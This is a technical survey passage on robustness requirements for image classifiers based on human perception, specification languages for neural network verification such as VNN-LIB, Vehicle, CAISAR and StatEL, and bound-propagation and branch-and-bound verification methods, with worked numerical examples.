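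In a small example from the paper, ResNet50 classifies three car photos and six brightened copies. It classifies one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly, so its accuracy is 33% on both sets and it satisfies correctness-preservation. Its prediction matches the one for the original on all three mildly brightened copies but on only five of the six copies overall, so it violates prediction-preservation. Since a classifier with 33% accuracy can satisfy correctness-preservation, an auditor also needs a threshold for accuracy on the originals.

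### Checking ResNet50 with Gaussian noise

To check a real classifier, Hu and colleagues draw random batches of original images, change each image by a random amount within the range, and compare the results. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise they used 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy copies, so the estimated reliability distance was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the upper bound on the distance must not exceed 0. Here it is

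$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 = 0.0145,$$

so ResNet50 fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, with an estimated distance of 0.0011, a standard deviation of 0.0045 and an upper bound of 0.0085.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence. They find this unsurprising, since nobody had trained these models on images covering the human-tolerated range. But the check is also very strict. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, the estimated distance would have to be −0.0100 or lower, so ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy photos. Larger batches would help by reducing the standard deviation. Permitting a small drop in accuracy would also help, and ResNet50 would pass if the requirement allowed a loss of 1.5 percentage points.

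The burden of proof also differs between people and models. People count as unaffected unless the data clearly show a drop in their accuracy, whereas a model counts as unaffected only if the data clearly show no drop. People could well fail the models' version of the check on the same images used to set the range.

In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) have since extended a standard process for writing safety arguments to cover changes such as frost and dimmer light. They ask that performance remain "reasonably unaffected", which more readily allows a small drop.

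### How the rankings differ from the benchmarks'

The severity levels of ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C do not match the human-tolerated ranges. ImageNet-C covers less than people can tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, and more for brightness. The choice of test images can change which of two networks scores higher. A specially trained network called RLAT was more accurate than an ordinary one on the frosted images in CIFAR-10-C (98.8% against 97.5%), but less accurate on images sampled from the human-tolerated range (94.1% against 95.7%).

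Some of the other differences are less convincing. For JPEG compression, Hu and colleagues single out a variant, RLATAugMixNoJSD, that came second of seven networks on accuracy but last on consistency, which they take as a weakness that can't be seen from accuracy alone. Its error rates were 0.6% on the originals and 3.4% on the compressed copies. An answer can change only if it was wrong before compression or is wrong afterwards, so at most 4.0% of the answers can have changed, yet they report 6.35%. RLAT's figures for JPEG compression conflict too. Its accuracy fell by 4.8 points, so at least 4.8% of its answers must have changed, but they report only 2.3%.

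On ImageNet, the differences are mostly too small to rank the networks. For Gaussian noise, the network with the highest accuracy came fifth of six on consistency, but the six distances for consistency all lie between −0.0002 and 0.0011, and the standard deviation for ResNet50 alone was 0.0045.

### Robustness over all degrees of visible change

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a related method without the limit in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They average a classifier's accuracy or consistency over the full range of visual change, from 0 (an untouched image) to 1 (no visual information left), with equal weight on every value. They tested 21 networks on 14 variations and collected comparison data from 7,718 people, who again saw each image for 200 milliseconds but chose among 16 classes.

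They first measured how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers by dividing the scale into 40 intervals and counting an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. Their own images covered 100%, 87% and 97%. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, which affects comparisons between models. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, but one was clearly better over the full scale.

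Shen and colleagues then compare each network with people. Let $h(v)$ be the accuracy of people at visual change $v$ and $n(v)$ that of the network. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance the network matches, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds human performance:

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,h(v)-n(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv} \qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,n(v)-h(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 n(v)\,dv}$$

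Suppose people are right 90% of the time up to a visual change of 0.8 and 30% of the time beyond it, while a network is right 80% and 50% of the time over the same two ranges. Average accuracy is 78% for people and 74% for the network. The network is 10 points less accurate than people over 80% of the scale, so its HMRI is $1 - 0.08/0.78 = 0.90$. It is 20 points more accurate over the remaining 20%, so its MRSI is $0.04/0.74 = 0.05$. Because the two indices are separate, higher accuracy on nearly unrecognisable images doesn't offset errors on clear ones.

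With Gaussian noise, no network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three best networks did better than people only when the visual change exceeded 0.85. These three reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency, but that comparison favours the networks because a network always gives the same answer to an unchanged image, while the human figures come from comparing different people's answers. The gap in accuracy between networks and people was largest for blur.

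Shen and colleagues narrowed the gap by training an ordinary ResNet-50 further on about 12,000 changed images. Its HMRI for accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost.

People's accuracy fell in much the same way under four types of noise, and also under five types of blur, so testers could save money by collecting human data for only one type in each group. To find such groups, Shen and colleagues suggest asking people whether two images have undergone the same kind of change. This takes about 5 minutes, compared with more than 5 hours for a full experiment. The model still needs a separate test for each type, because most networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.8.

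### Using human accuracy as the scale

Recent work has done away with the image-quality score. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, define the severity of a distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. They convert each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the average converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. If people typically get 95% of undistorted images right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the converted scale, a distortion that lowers their accuracy to 80% has a score of −3.1.

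Xu and colleagues applied this to existing data on 65 distortion settings. The scores fell into four groups, from settings that hardly affected people's performance to settings where people could only guess. They exclude the last group when comparing models with people, and an auditor could end a range at the same boundary. The method also works for changes that VIF can't handle. But it gives one score to a whole setting rather than to each image, and these data had only four participants per setting.

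Many researchers still set severity without human data. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adjusts six simulated camera faults until two image-similarity scores reach target values. At their strongest levels, these faults are still often harsher than the natural variations.

### Bad results hidden by an average

Correctness-preservation concerns average accuracy over the range, so good results at some severities can hide bad ones at others. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on the original images. Mild brightening helps it, so it gets 85% on three quarters of the changed images, but it gets only 65% on the brightest quarter. Its average is still 80%, so it passes. A more accurate classifier can offset less of a loss this way. If it gets 99.5% of the originals right, it can gain at most half a percentage point at any severity.

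The result also depends on how the auditor samples the images. Hu and colleagues sample the settings of each variation evenly, which leaves the amount of visual change unevenly distributed. They acknowledge that the right mix of images depends on the application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

A classifier can do worse on mild changes than on severe ones. Saxena and colleagues found that frosted-glass blur hurt the models in their tests most at its lowest level and least at its highest. Shen and colleagues could miss such a pattern because they fit their results with a curve that never rises, which smooths away a dip followed by a recovery.

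A later version of the requirements addresses part of the problem. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it, with separate limits for each. According to the online supplement *Reliability Requirements*, the requirement for each part must also hold at smaller limits, which can expose bad results at low severities. The classifier in the brightness example would still pass, because its accuracy is high until the final quarter. The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy separately for each interval of visual change.

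### Other images and other tasks

The limits are valid only for images like those in the experiment. People tolerated JPEG compression up to a visual change of 0.94 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on the small, blurry photos of CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues accept this restriction and suggest that road scenes from the same area, taken with similar cameras, could share one set of limits. To test whether the limits carry over to new images from the same collection, they recalculated the human curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant differences from the full set. This is weak evidence, since a difference would have been surprising when each subset was drawn from the full set.

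The task was also very easy. A blurred shape may be enough to tell a car from something else, but not an ambulance from a delivery van, so the range for a finer distinction would probably be narrower. Hu and colleagues explain that they had to limit the task and the number of variations to fit their budget. The experiment with 16 classes partly addresses this limitation. For complex tasks, *DecompoVision* reuses human data for the parts they have in common, which can cut the time for experiments by a third. Testing the parts separately also showed that two detectors with the same overall precision had different weaknesses. One came closer to the requirement for finding people in photos, and the other to the requirement for naming what it had found.

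### Is human performance the right standard?

A human baseline can be too low. Hu and colleagues showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds to keep the comparison with machines fair, but someone who can look for longer may recognise a car through heavier frost, and a safety requirement should reflect what a driver could see. Machines can also outperform people who have more time. Li and colleagues gave their volunteers 2.5 seconds per image and a bonus for good results, and the best model was still far ahead of the best person on photos covered with stickers or geometric shapes. A range based on human performance would not require a model to perform that well. A low baseline matters less if the requirement is only a minimum, which is how Hu and colleagues described it in 2020.

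The baseline can also be too high. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for models to match, but they keep it as the baseline, citing the psychologist Chaz Firestone's guidelines for fair comparisons between people and machines. They suggest that training on the full range might enable models to pass. The retraining results only partly support this, since an HMRI of 0.77 still leaves a substantial gap.

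A more basic problem is that the requirements concern averages, while "if a human can see it, so should your system" is a claim about individual images. A classifier can match people's accuracy and still fail on photos that nearly everyone gets right, if it succeeds on others that people find hard. Xu and colleagues found that people tend to misclassify the same images as each other, and that no model came close to agreeing with people this much. Under mild distortion, vision transformers, a widely used type of network, were often the most accurate models, yet their errors resembled people's the least. To test a classifier against the claim about individual images, an auditor could use only changed images that all five viewers classified correctly and count every error as a failure.

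## Languages for writing specifications

A verifier needs a specification file written in a language that a program can read. One small requirement is enough to compare the main languages. In this example, an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier assigns it to one of three classes, numbered 0 to 2. The correct class is 0, and the requirement is that the classifier must still choose it if neither pixel changes by more than 0.1.

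### VNN-LIB 1.0

Most verifiers take two files. One holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that describes a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication. The other holds the specification in VNN-LIB, the standard language of the annual verification competition. In version 1.0, the requirement comes down to five assertions:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
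(assert (>= X_1 0.7))
(assert (<= X_1 0.9))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

`X_0` and `X_1` are the pixels, and `Y_0`, `Y_1` and `Y_2` are the scores of the three classes. Operators come first, so `(>= X_0 0.4)` means the first pixel is at least 0.4. The first four lines keep each pixel within 0.1 of its original value. The last line is true if class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0, which the requirement forbids.

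The file therefore describes a counterexample. For a network $f$, the verifier has to decide whether

$$\exists x:\; 0.4 \le x_0 \le 0.6,\;\; 0.7 \le x_1 \le 0.9,\;\; \big(f(x)_1 \ge f(x)_0 \;\text{ or }\; f(x)_2 \ge f(x)_0\big).$$

If no input meets all the assertions, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the requirement. If the query is satisfiable, the classifier violates the requirement.

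*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the person who writes the file has to reverse the requirement by hand. This is easy to get wrong. If somebody writes `and` instead of `or` in the last line, an altered image with scores of 2, 3 and 1 for classes 0, 1 and 2 is wrongly classified as class 1 but no longer counts as a counterexample, because class 2 scores below class 0. The verifier could then report that it has proved the requirement for a classifier that violates it.

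The files are also very long. For images with 792 input values, Cordeiro and colleagues needed a couple of thousand lines to write a specification that takes one line of mathematics. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it needs 301,056 limits, a lower and an upper limit for each value.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four more basic faults in version 1.0. Version 1.0 has no formal syntax, so different verifiers accept incompatible variants of it. It has no types, so a file can't specify whether its numbers are exact or rounded as a computer would round them. It has no formal semantics (a rule that determines which mathematical problem a file represents), so nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem. It covers only one network with one input and one output. Users have worked around this last limit by merging several networks into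 one ONNX file, but then they verify a different file from the ones they deploy.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Roy and colleagues designed version 2.0 to correct these faults. After a line with the version number, the same requirement becomes:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.7) (<= X[1] 0.9)))
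(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The first three lines declare a network whose input `X` is a list of two numbers and whose output `Y` is a list of three. These lists are tensors, which can have more dimensions, such as `[3,224,224]` for a colour photo. The assertions still describe a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" still means "proved". The names `classifier`, `X` and `Y` don't have to match anything in the ONNX file, because the user links them to the file when starting the verifier, so a developer can export the network again without rewriting the specification.

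Every number has a type, here `float32`, the 32-bit rounded format that most networks use. A checker can reject a file that compares two different types or refers to a third pixel in a two-pixel image. A user can also declare all tensors as `real`, which states explicitly that the verifier may treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Many verifiers have always made this assumption, although Szász and colleagues showed how differences between exact and rounded arithmetic can mislead them.

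Assertions can also describe a named variation. Suppose the requirement covers dimming by up to 30% instead of separate changes to each pixel. Dimming multiplies both pixels by the same factor, so the two assertions about `X` become:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.35) (<= X[0] 0.5)))
(assert (== (* 0.8 X[0]) (* 0.5 X[1])))
```

The equation keeps the ratio between the two pixels fixed, so if the first falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the second must fall from 0.8 to 0.56. With separate limits for each pixel, the query would also cover images in which only one gets darker, and a classifier could fail on those without failing on any evenly dimmed image.

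A file can declare several networks. If a second declaration contains `(equal-to classifier)`, the new network refers to the same ONNX file as `classifier` but has its own inputs. The user can then ask whether any two images differ by at most 0.1 per pixel but get different answers. This query covers every pair of images, whereas the original covers only the surroundings of one image. The alternative `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a classifier before and after retraining. Both declarations let a verifier reuse results about one network when it analyses the other. Another new declaration, `declare-hidden`, gives access to values inside the network, such as the codes that an encoder produces.

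The meaning of a query depends on what the network computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. ONNX also keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB 2.0 relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply, including its number types, a way to refer to values inside a model, and the mathematical function that each model computes. A new version of ONNX then requires an update to the network theory but not to VNN-LIB.

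With this approach, the semantics of VNN-LIB will be exact only once someone supplies an exact semantics for ONNX, and nobody has yet done so. A working group started on one for part of ONNX in 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Declaring numbers as `float32` doesn't fully determine the results, because ONNX doesn't record the order of the operations, which affects the rounding.

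Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This rules out contradictions between the syntax, the types and the semantics. Developers could use the Agda definitions to prove that a verifier is correct, but the definitions alone don't show this for any existing verifier. The standard also comes with a parser and type checker that other tools can use. The grammar rejects one of the paper's examples because the network name `f-copy` contains a hyphen, which isn't allowed in names.

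Uptake of version 2.0 has been quick, at least nominally. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification. All of them also had a version 1.0 specification, which tools used when they did not support a construct in the newer one. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, existed solely in version 2.0. They account for 200 of the 3,618 problems, so most of the competition did not depend on the new features. The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 next year.

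### Vehicle

VNN-LIB is a language for verifiers, and people rarely want to write hundreds of thousands of limits themselves. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe a language for people, with a compiler that produces the verifier's queries. The example requirement looks like this, in a form adapted from Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a chapter of its tutorial:

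```
type Image = Tensor Real [2]
type Label = Index 3

@network
classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [3]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

small : Image -> Bool
small change = forall i . -epsilon <= change ! i <= epsilon

picks : Image -> Label -> Bool
picks x k = forall j . j != k => classifier x ! k > classifier x ! j

keepsLabel : Image -> Label -> Bool
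keepsLabel x k = forall change .
  small change and valid (x + change) => picks (x + change) k
```

The first two lines define an image as two numbers and a label as one of three classes. The lines after `@network` declare a classifier that turns an image into three scores, and `@parameter` introduces the limit `epsilon`, which the user sets to 0.1 when running Vehicle. An image is `valid` if every pixel lies between 0 and 1, where `x ! i` means pixel `i` of `x`. A change is `small` if it alters no pixel by more than `epsilon`. The classifier `picks` label `k` if `k` scores higher than every other label. The last definition combines these into the condition that the classifier picks `k` for every small change that leaves a valid image.

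The user states what should be true, and the compiler does the reversal. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the only differences are the sizes in the first lines and a second index for the pixels. The user can also apply the definition to a whole file of images:

```
@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
photos : Vector Image n

@dataset
answers : Vector Label n

@property
robust : Vector Bool n
robust = foreach i . keepsLabel (photos ! i) (answers ! i)
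```

Vehicle determines the number of images, `n`, from the files. `foreach` produces a separate verdict for each image, whereas `forall` would produce a single verdict on whether the classifier is robust around every image. The Vehicle tutorial describes robustness around every image as unlikely.

The compiler can produce three kinds of output from one specification. For verification, it writes queries for Marabou, an existing verifier. For training, it writes a loss function, whose value grows the further the network is from meeting the requirement and which training tries to reduce. Training this way doesn't guarantee that the network will meet the requirement, so verification is still necessary. The third output is for proof assistants, where a user can combine a result about the network with a proof about the system around it. Without such a tool, users have to write the same requirement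 in three different languages and trust that the versions match. Cordeiro and colleagues report that training and verification have used conflicting versions, even for simple robustness requirements.

Vehicle does not extend what Marabou can verify. Marabou handles only linear constraints, so it can't use the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, which involves squares. It also can't handle requirements that mix "for every" and "there is" in certain ways. In both cases, Vehicle gives an error message identifying the part of the specification that caused the problem, which is useful because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

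### The embedding gap

People state requirements in metres, degrees or brightness levels, but a network usually receives numbers that some earlier step has rescaled. The embedding gap is the distance between the two. Daggitt and colleagues illustrate it with a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line, $p$ and $q$, and chooses a change in sideways velocity, $v$. To prove that the car never leaves the road, they need the following property:

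$$\text{if } |p| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |q| \le 3.25 \text{ metres, then } |v + 2p - q| < 1.25.$$

Before the readings reach the network, a rescaling step converts them from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1 by computing $p' = (p+4)/8$ and $q' = (q+4)/8$. After rescaling, the limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and a violation means that $v + 16p' - 8q'$ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. An engineer can check the version in metres against the road but would struggle to check the rescaled one. In Vehicle, the user writes the version in metres together with the rescaling formula, and the compiler derives two queries, one for each kind of violation. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

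Photos have the same problem. Suppose a requirement allows each pixel to change by 10 brightness levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The software first divides by 255, which makes the limit 0.039. It then subtracts an average and divides by 0.25, which raises the limit to 0.157. If somebody enters 0.039 as the limit for a network that receives the fully rescaled numbers, the verifier's proof is correct but covers changes of only 2.5 levels, a quarter of the range in the requirement.

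Categorical inputs cause a different difficulty. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. An exact specification allows only these two values, but each input restricted in this way makes verification much slower. Users therefore often allow any value from 0 to 1, and the verifier may then return a counterexample with a value such as 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

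The general argument has three parts. Let $e$ be the step that turns real-world quantities into network inputs, $f$ the network, and $u$ the step that turns its outputs back into real-world quantities. Let $s(\cdot)$ be the rest of the system. To show that the whole system $s(u \circ f \circ e)$ has a property $\Psi$, it is enough to prove

$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\; \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).$$

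Here $\Xi$ is the property expressed in the numbers the network uses, and $\Phi$ is the property expressed in real-world units. A verifier can prove the first statement. The second is the embedding gap, which Vehicle's compiler closes by deriving $\Xi$ from $\Phi$. A proof assistant can handle the third.

This works only if the user can write down $e$. Dimming has a simple formula, but no short formula turns a head angle into pixels, so Vehicle alone can't express "within 30 degrees of the camera". Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to vision and language, which lack clear definitions of correct behaviour.

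Vehicle is easier to apply where the inputs are measurements. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used it for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys if too much is given. They stated the safety property in clinical units and loaded the numbers used for rescaling from a file. They then proved in the proof assistant Rocq that a network with this property never raises the drug's concentration in the blood above the safe limit, however many doses it gives. The proof relies on a simplified model of the body, and the training data were synthetic.

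In 2025 Vehicle could export only to Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), and proved the car's safety in all four. The network stays outside the proof assistant, since it may have millions of weights. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops being valid if somebody retrains the network. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't yet have this safeguard. In all four, the user has to trust Vehicle's compiler as well as the proof assistant.

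### CAISAR

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, also lets people write specifications at a higher level, but it works with many more verifiers. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe translations for nine tools, including Marabou, PyRAT and αβ-CROWN. Its language is WhyML, which comes from an older platform for verifying ordinary programs. The core of the example requirement is:

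```
goal keeps_label:
  let nn = Model.read_model "classifier.onnx" in
  let photos = Dataset.read_dataset "photos.csv" in
  let eps = (0.1:t) in
  CSV.forall_ photos (fun k x ->
    forall x2.
      has_length x2 (length x) ->
      FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds x2 ->
      ClassRobustVector.bounded_by_epsilon (x2 - x) eps ->
      forall j. Label.valid label_bounds j -> j <> k ->
        (nn @@ x2)[k] .> (nn @@ x2)[j])
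```

The three `let` lines load the network and the labelled images and set the limit `eps` to 0.1. The next line goes through the images, calling each one `x` and its label `k`. `x2` stands for any changed image of the same size whose pixels are in the valid range and differ from those of `x` by at most `eps`. The last two lines require label `k` to score higher than every other valid label `j`, where `nn @@ x2` means the network's scores for `x2`. Earlier lines in the file define the valid ranges.

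A CAISAR specification can load several networks, feed the output of one into another and do arithmetic. Some verifiers accept only one network, so CAISAR builds a new ONNX network that contains all the original networks, with the arithmetic as extra layers. The remaining query is simple enough to write in VNN-LIB 1.0. The same technique could work for dimming, with a first layer that computes the dimmed image from the severity $s$. The network would then have only one input, $0 \le s \le 0.3$, however many pixels the image has.

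A verifier may be unable to settle a requirement even when a specification language can express it. Alberti and colleagues tested three verifiers on a chain of two networks in which the second had to keep its answer when the input to the first changed slightly. Within an hour, one verifier failed to prove the property, most likely because it found a counterexample, and the other two ran out of time. Every verifier ran out of time when checking whether the outputs of two networks always stay within 0.125 of each other.

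CAISAR handles the embedding gap by adding the rescaling to the network as layers. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten properties of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. With the extra layers, a property about a slow intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away can be written with that distance in feet. But the layers made verification harder. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in the rescaled numbers, but only two in the original units, and it timed out on the other eight. Another verifier, nnenum, gave answers for all ten properties in the rescaled numbers, but only seven in the original units, and it crashed on the other three.

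A Python version of Marabou did worse, reporting counterexamples to four properties that Marabou itself had proved. In one case it did so even without the added layers. Differences in rounding may be part of the reason. CAISAR at least revealed the conflicting answers, because it can send one specification to several verifiers. Vehicle avoids the added layers by rewriting the limits, but it relies on Marabou alone for verification.

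### Counting outside the language

None of the specifications so far includes a required success rate, such as 95%. A verifier's query covers one region of inputs, here the surroundings of one image, and returns yes, no or undecided. To check whether a classifier is robust on at least 95% of 500 test images, a user of Vehicle gets a verdict for each image and counts how many are robust. For handwritten digits, Vehicle's tutorial shows nine queries per image, which matches one for each wrong digit, so 500 images take 4,500 queries. Readers of the tutorial then calculate the success rate themselves and enter it in a table.

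A specification could in principle require at least 475 of 500 images to be robust. Using only "and" and "or", the obvious way to write this is to list all of the roughly $10^{42}$ possible sets of 475 images. Counting the robust images after verification is far easier, but the threshold, the choice of test images and the treatment of undecided cases are then in a separate script, which Vehicle's compiler and the proof assistants don't check. Two auditors could use identical specifications and still report different results because one leaves out the images on which the verifier timed out.

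A count of verdicts also gives only the share of images that the classifier gets right at every severity. It can't show whether the classifier meets the other reading of the requirement, which is 95% accuracy at each severity separately. To verify that, a tool would have to search for a single severity at which the classifier gets more than 5% of the test images wrong. With 500 images, one query would need 500 copies of the network and some way to count the errors.

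### StatEL

Logic can express such percentages directly. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) does this with statistical epistemic logic (StatEL). Unlike an ordinary formula, which is true or false of a single input, a StatEL formula can be true or false of a whole test set.

For a classifier that looks for glasses, let $h(x)$ mean that the person in photo $x$ is wearing glasses and $\psi(x)$ that the classifier answers "glasses". The symbol $\mathbb{P}_I$ means "with a probability in the interval $I$", and $\supset$ restricts attention to the photos that meet the condition on its left. Three common measures then become

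$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy:} \quad & \mathbb{P}_I\,(\psi(x) \leftrightarrow h(x)) \\
\text{recall:} \quad & h(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_I\,\psi(x) \\
\text{precision:} \quad & \psi(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_I\,h(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose 40 of 100 photos show a person wearing glasses, and the classifier labels 38 of them "glasses" but also gives that label to 3 of the others. It is right on $38 + 57 = 95$ photos, so its accuracy is 95%. Recall is the share of photos with glasses that it labels "glasses", $38/40 = 95\%$. Precision is the share of its "glasses" labels that are right, $38/41 = 92.7\%$. With $I = [0.95, 1]$, the accuracy and recall formulas are true of this test set and the precision formula is false. For classifiers with more than two classes, the accuracy formula treats one class at a time. If the formula concerns the digit 7, a 3 that the classifier labels as a 5 counts as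 correct, because neither the predicted digit nor the true digit is 7.

Robustness needs one more symbol. $\mathsf{K}_\varepsilon$ means that a formula is true of every test set within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the actual one, for example every test set in which no photo has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. So

$$\mathsf{K}_\varepsilon\big(h(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_{[0.95,1]}\,\psi(x)\big)$$

requires a recall of at least 95% however the photos change within that limit. Kawamoto points out that any other measure can take the place of recall, which gives requirements such as precision under changed inputs that Kawamoto had not seen in earlier work on robustness.

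The notation can also distinguish the two readings of the 95% requirement. If $\mathsf{K}$ covers test sets in which each photo may change independently, the worst test set contains the most harmful version of every photo, so the formula concerns the share of photos that the classifier gets right under every change. If $\mathsf{K}$ covers only test sets in which all photos are equally dim, the formula concerns recall at each brightness.

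Kawamoto's paper leaves methods for checking these formulas to future work. Checking them is hard because there may be infinitely many test sets within the distance $\varepsilon$, and because $h(x)$ depends on what a person would see in the photo, which has no mathematical definition. For a fixed set of labelled photos, however, a verifier for single images can check the formula in which each photo changes in its own way, provided that no permitted change affects the right label. That formula is true exactly when the classifier is robust on at least 95% of the photos with glasses, so the user can run the verifier on each of those photos and count how many pass.

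## Proving a specification for every input in a range

Even a narrow range of severities contains too many inputs to test one by one. A verifier instead computes bounds on the network's scores that hold for every input in the range. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin stays above zero over the whole range, the classifier classifies every input in it correctly.

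### Interval bound propagation

A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let its input $t$ be a severity between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(t), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-t), \qquad m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2,$$

where $m$ is the margin. When $t$ is positive, $h_1$ equals $t$ and $h_2$ is 0. When $t$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ equals $-t$. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is therefore never more than 1, and the margin never drops below 0.5. The specification is true.

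Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each value in the network, one operation at a time. Since $t$ and $-t$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in $[0, 1]$. The lower bound on the margin is then $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, which is below zero, so the method cannot prove that the specification holds.

A margin of −0.5 would require $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to be 1, and therefore $t$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method allows for this impossible case because it keeps an interval for each of $h_1$ and $h_2$ but not the fact that both depend on $t$. The same weakness prevented a verifier from showing that $x - x$ is always 0.

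For a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ with each $x_j$ between $\underline{x}_j$ and $\overline{x}_j$, the lower limit is

$$\underline{z} = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j \underline{x}_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j \overline{x}_j,$$

and the upper limit swaps $\underline{x}_j$ and $\overline{x}_j$. A ReLU needs no formula of its own, since applying it to both limits gives the new limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

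### Branch and bound

Splitting the range at $t = 0$ makes the proof work. On the right half, $t$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so $h_2$ is 0, $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and the margin is at least $1.5 - 1 - 0 = 0.5$. On the left half, $h_1$ is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole range, so the margin is at least 0.5 for every input in it.

Branch and bound does this systematically. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier first computes a lower limit for the original problem and stops if the limit is above zero. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and creates a subproblem for each case. Within each subproblem, that ReLU is a linear function and no longer adds error. The verifier repeats the process on both subproblems and has a proof once every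 remaining subproblem has a limit above zero. It can also split the input range directly, as in the example.

The procedure always ends, because the network has a finite number of ReLUs to split. But $k$ undecided ReLUs can lead to $2^k$ subproblems, which is over a billion when $k = 30$. Many tools therefore try an attack first, since one counterexample makes the search unnecessary.

Ren and colleagues save time by checking fewer subproblems. They found that splitting rarely makes the limit worse. In four of their five networks, more than 97% of the paths from the original problem to a final subproblem showed no drop in the limit at any split. In the fifth, 72% of the paths showed no drop. Their tool therefore splits several ReLUs at once and, when it gets a proof, checks how few splits would have been enough. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems with digits and CIFAR-10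 photos.

An older complete method, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), gives each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, then uses a general optimisation program to do the search. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still uses this method for smaller networks.

### Linear bounds

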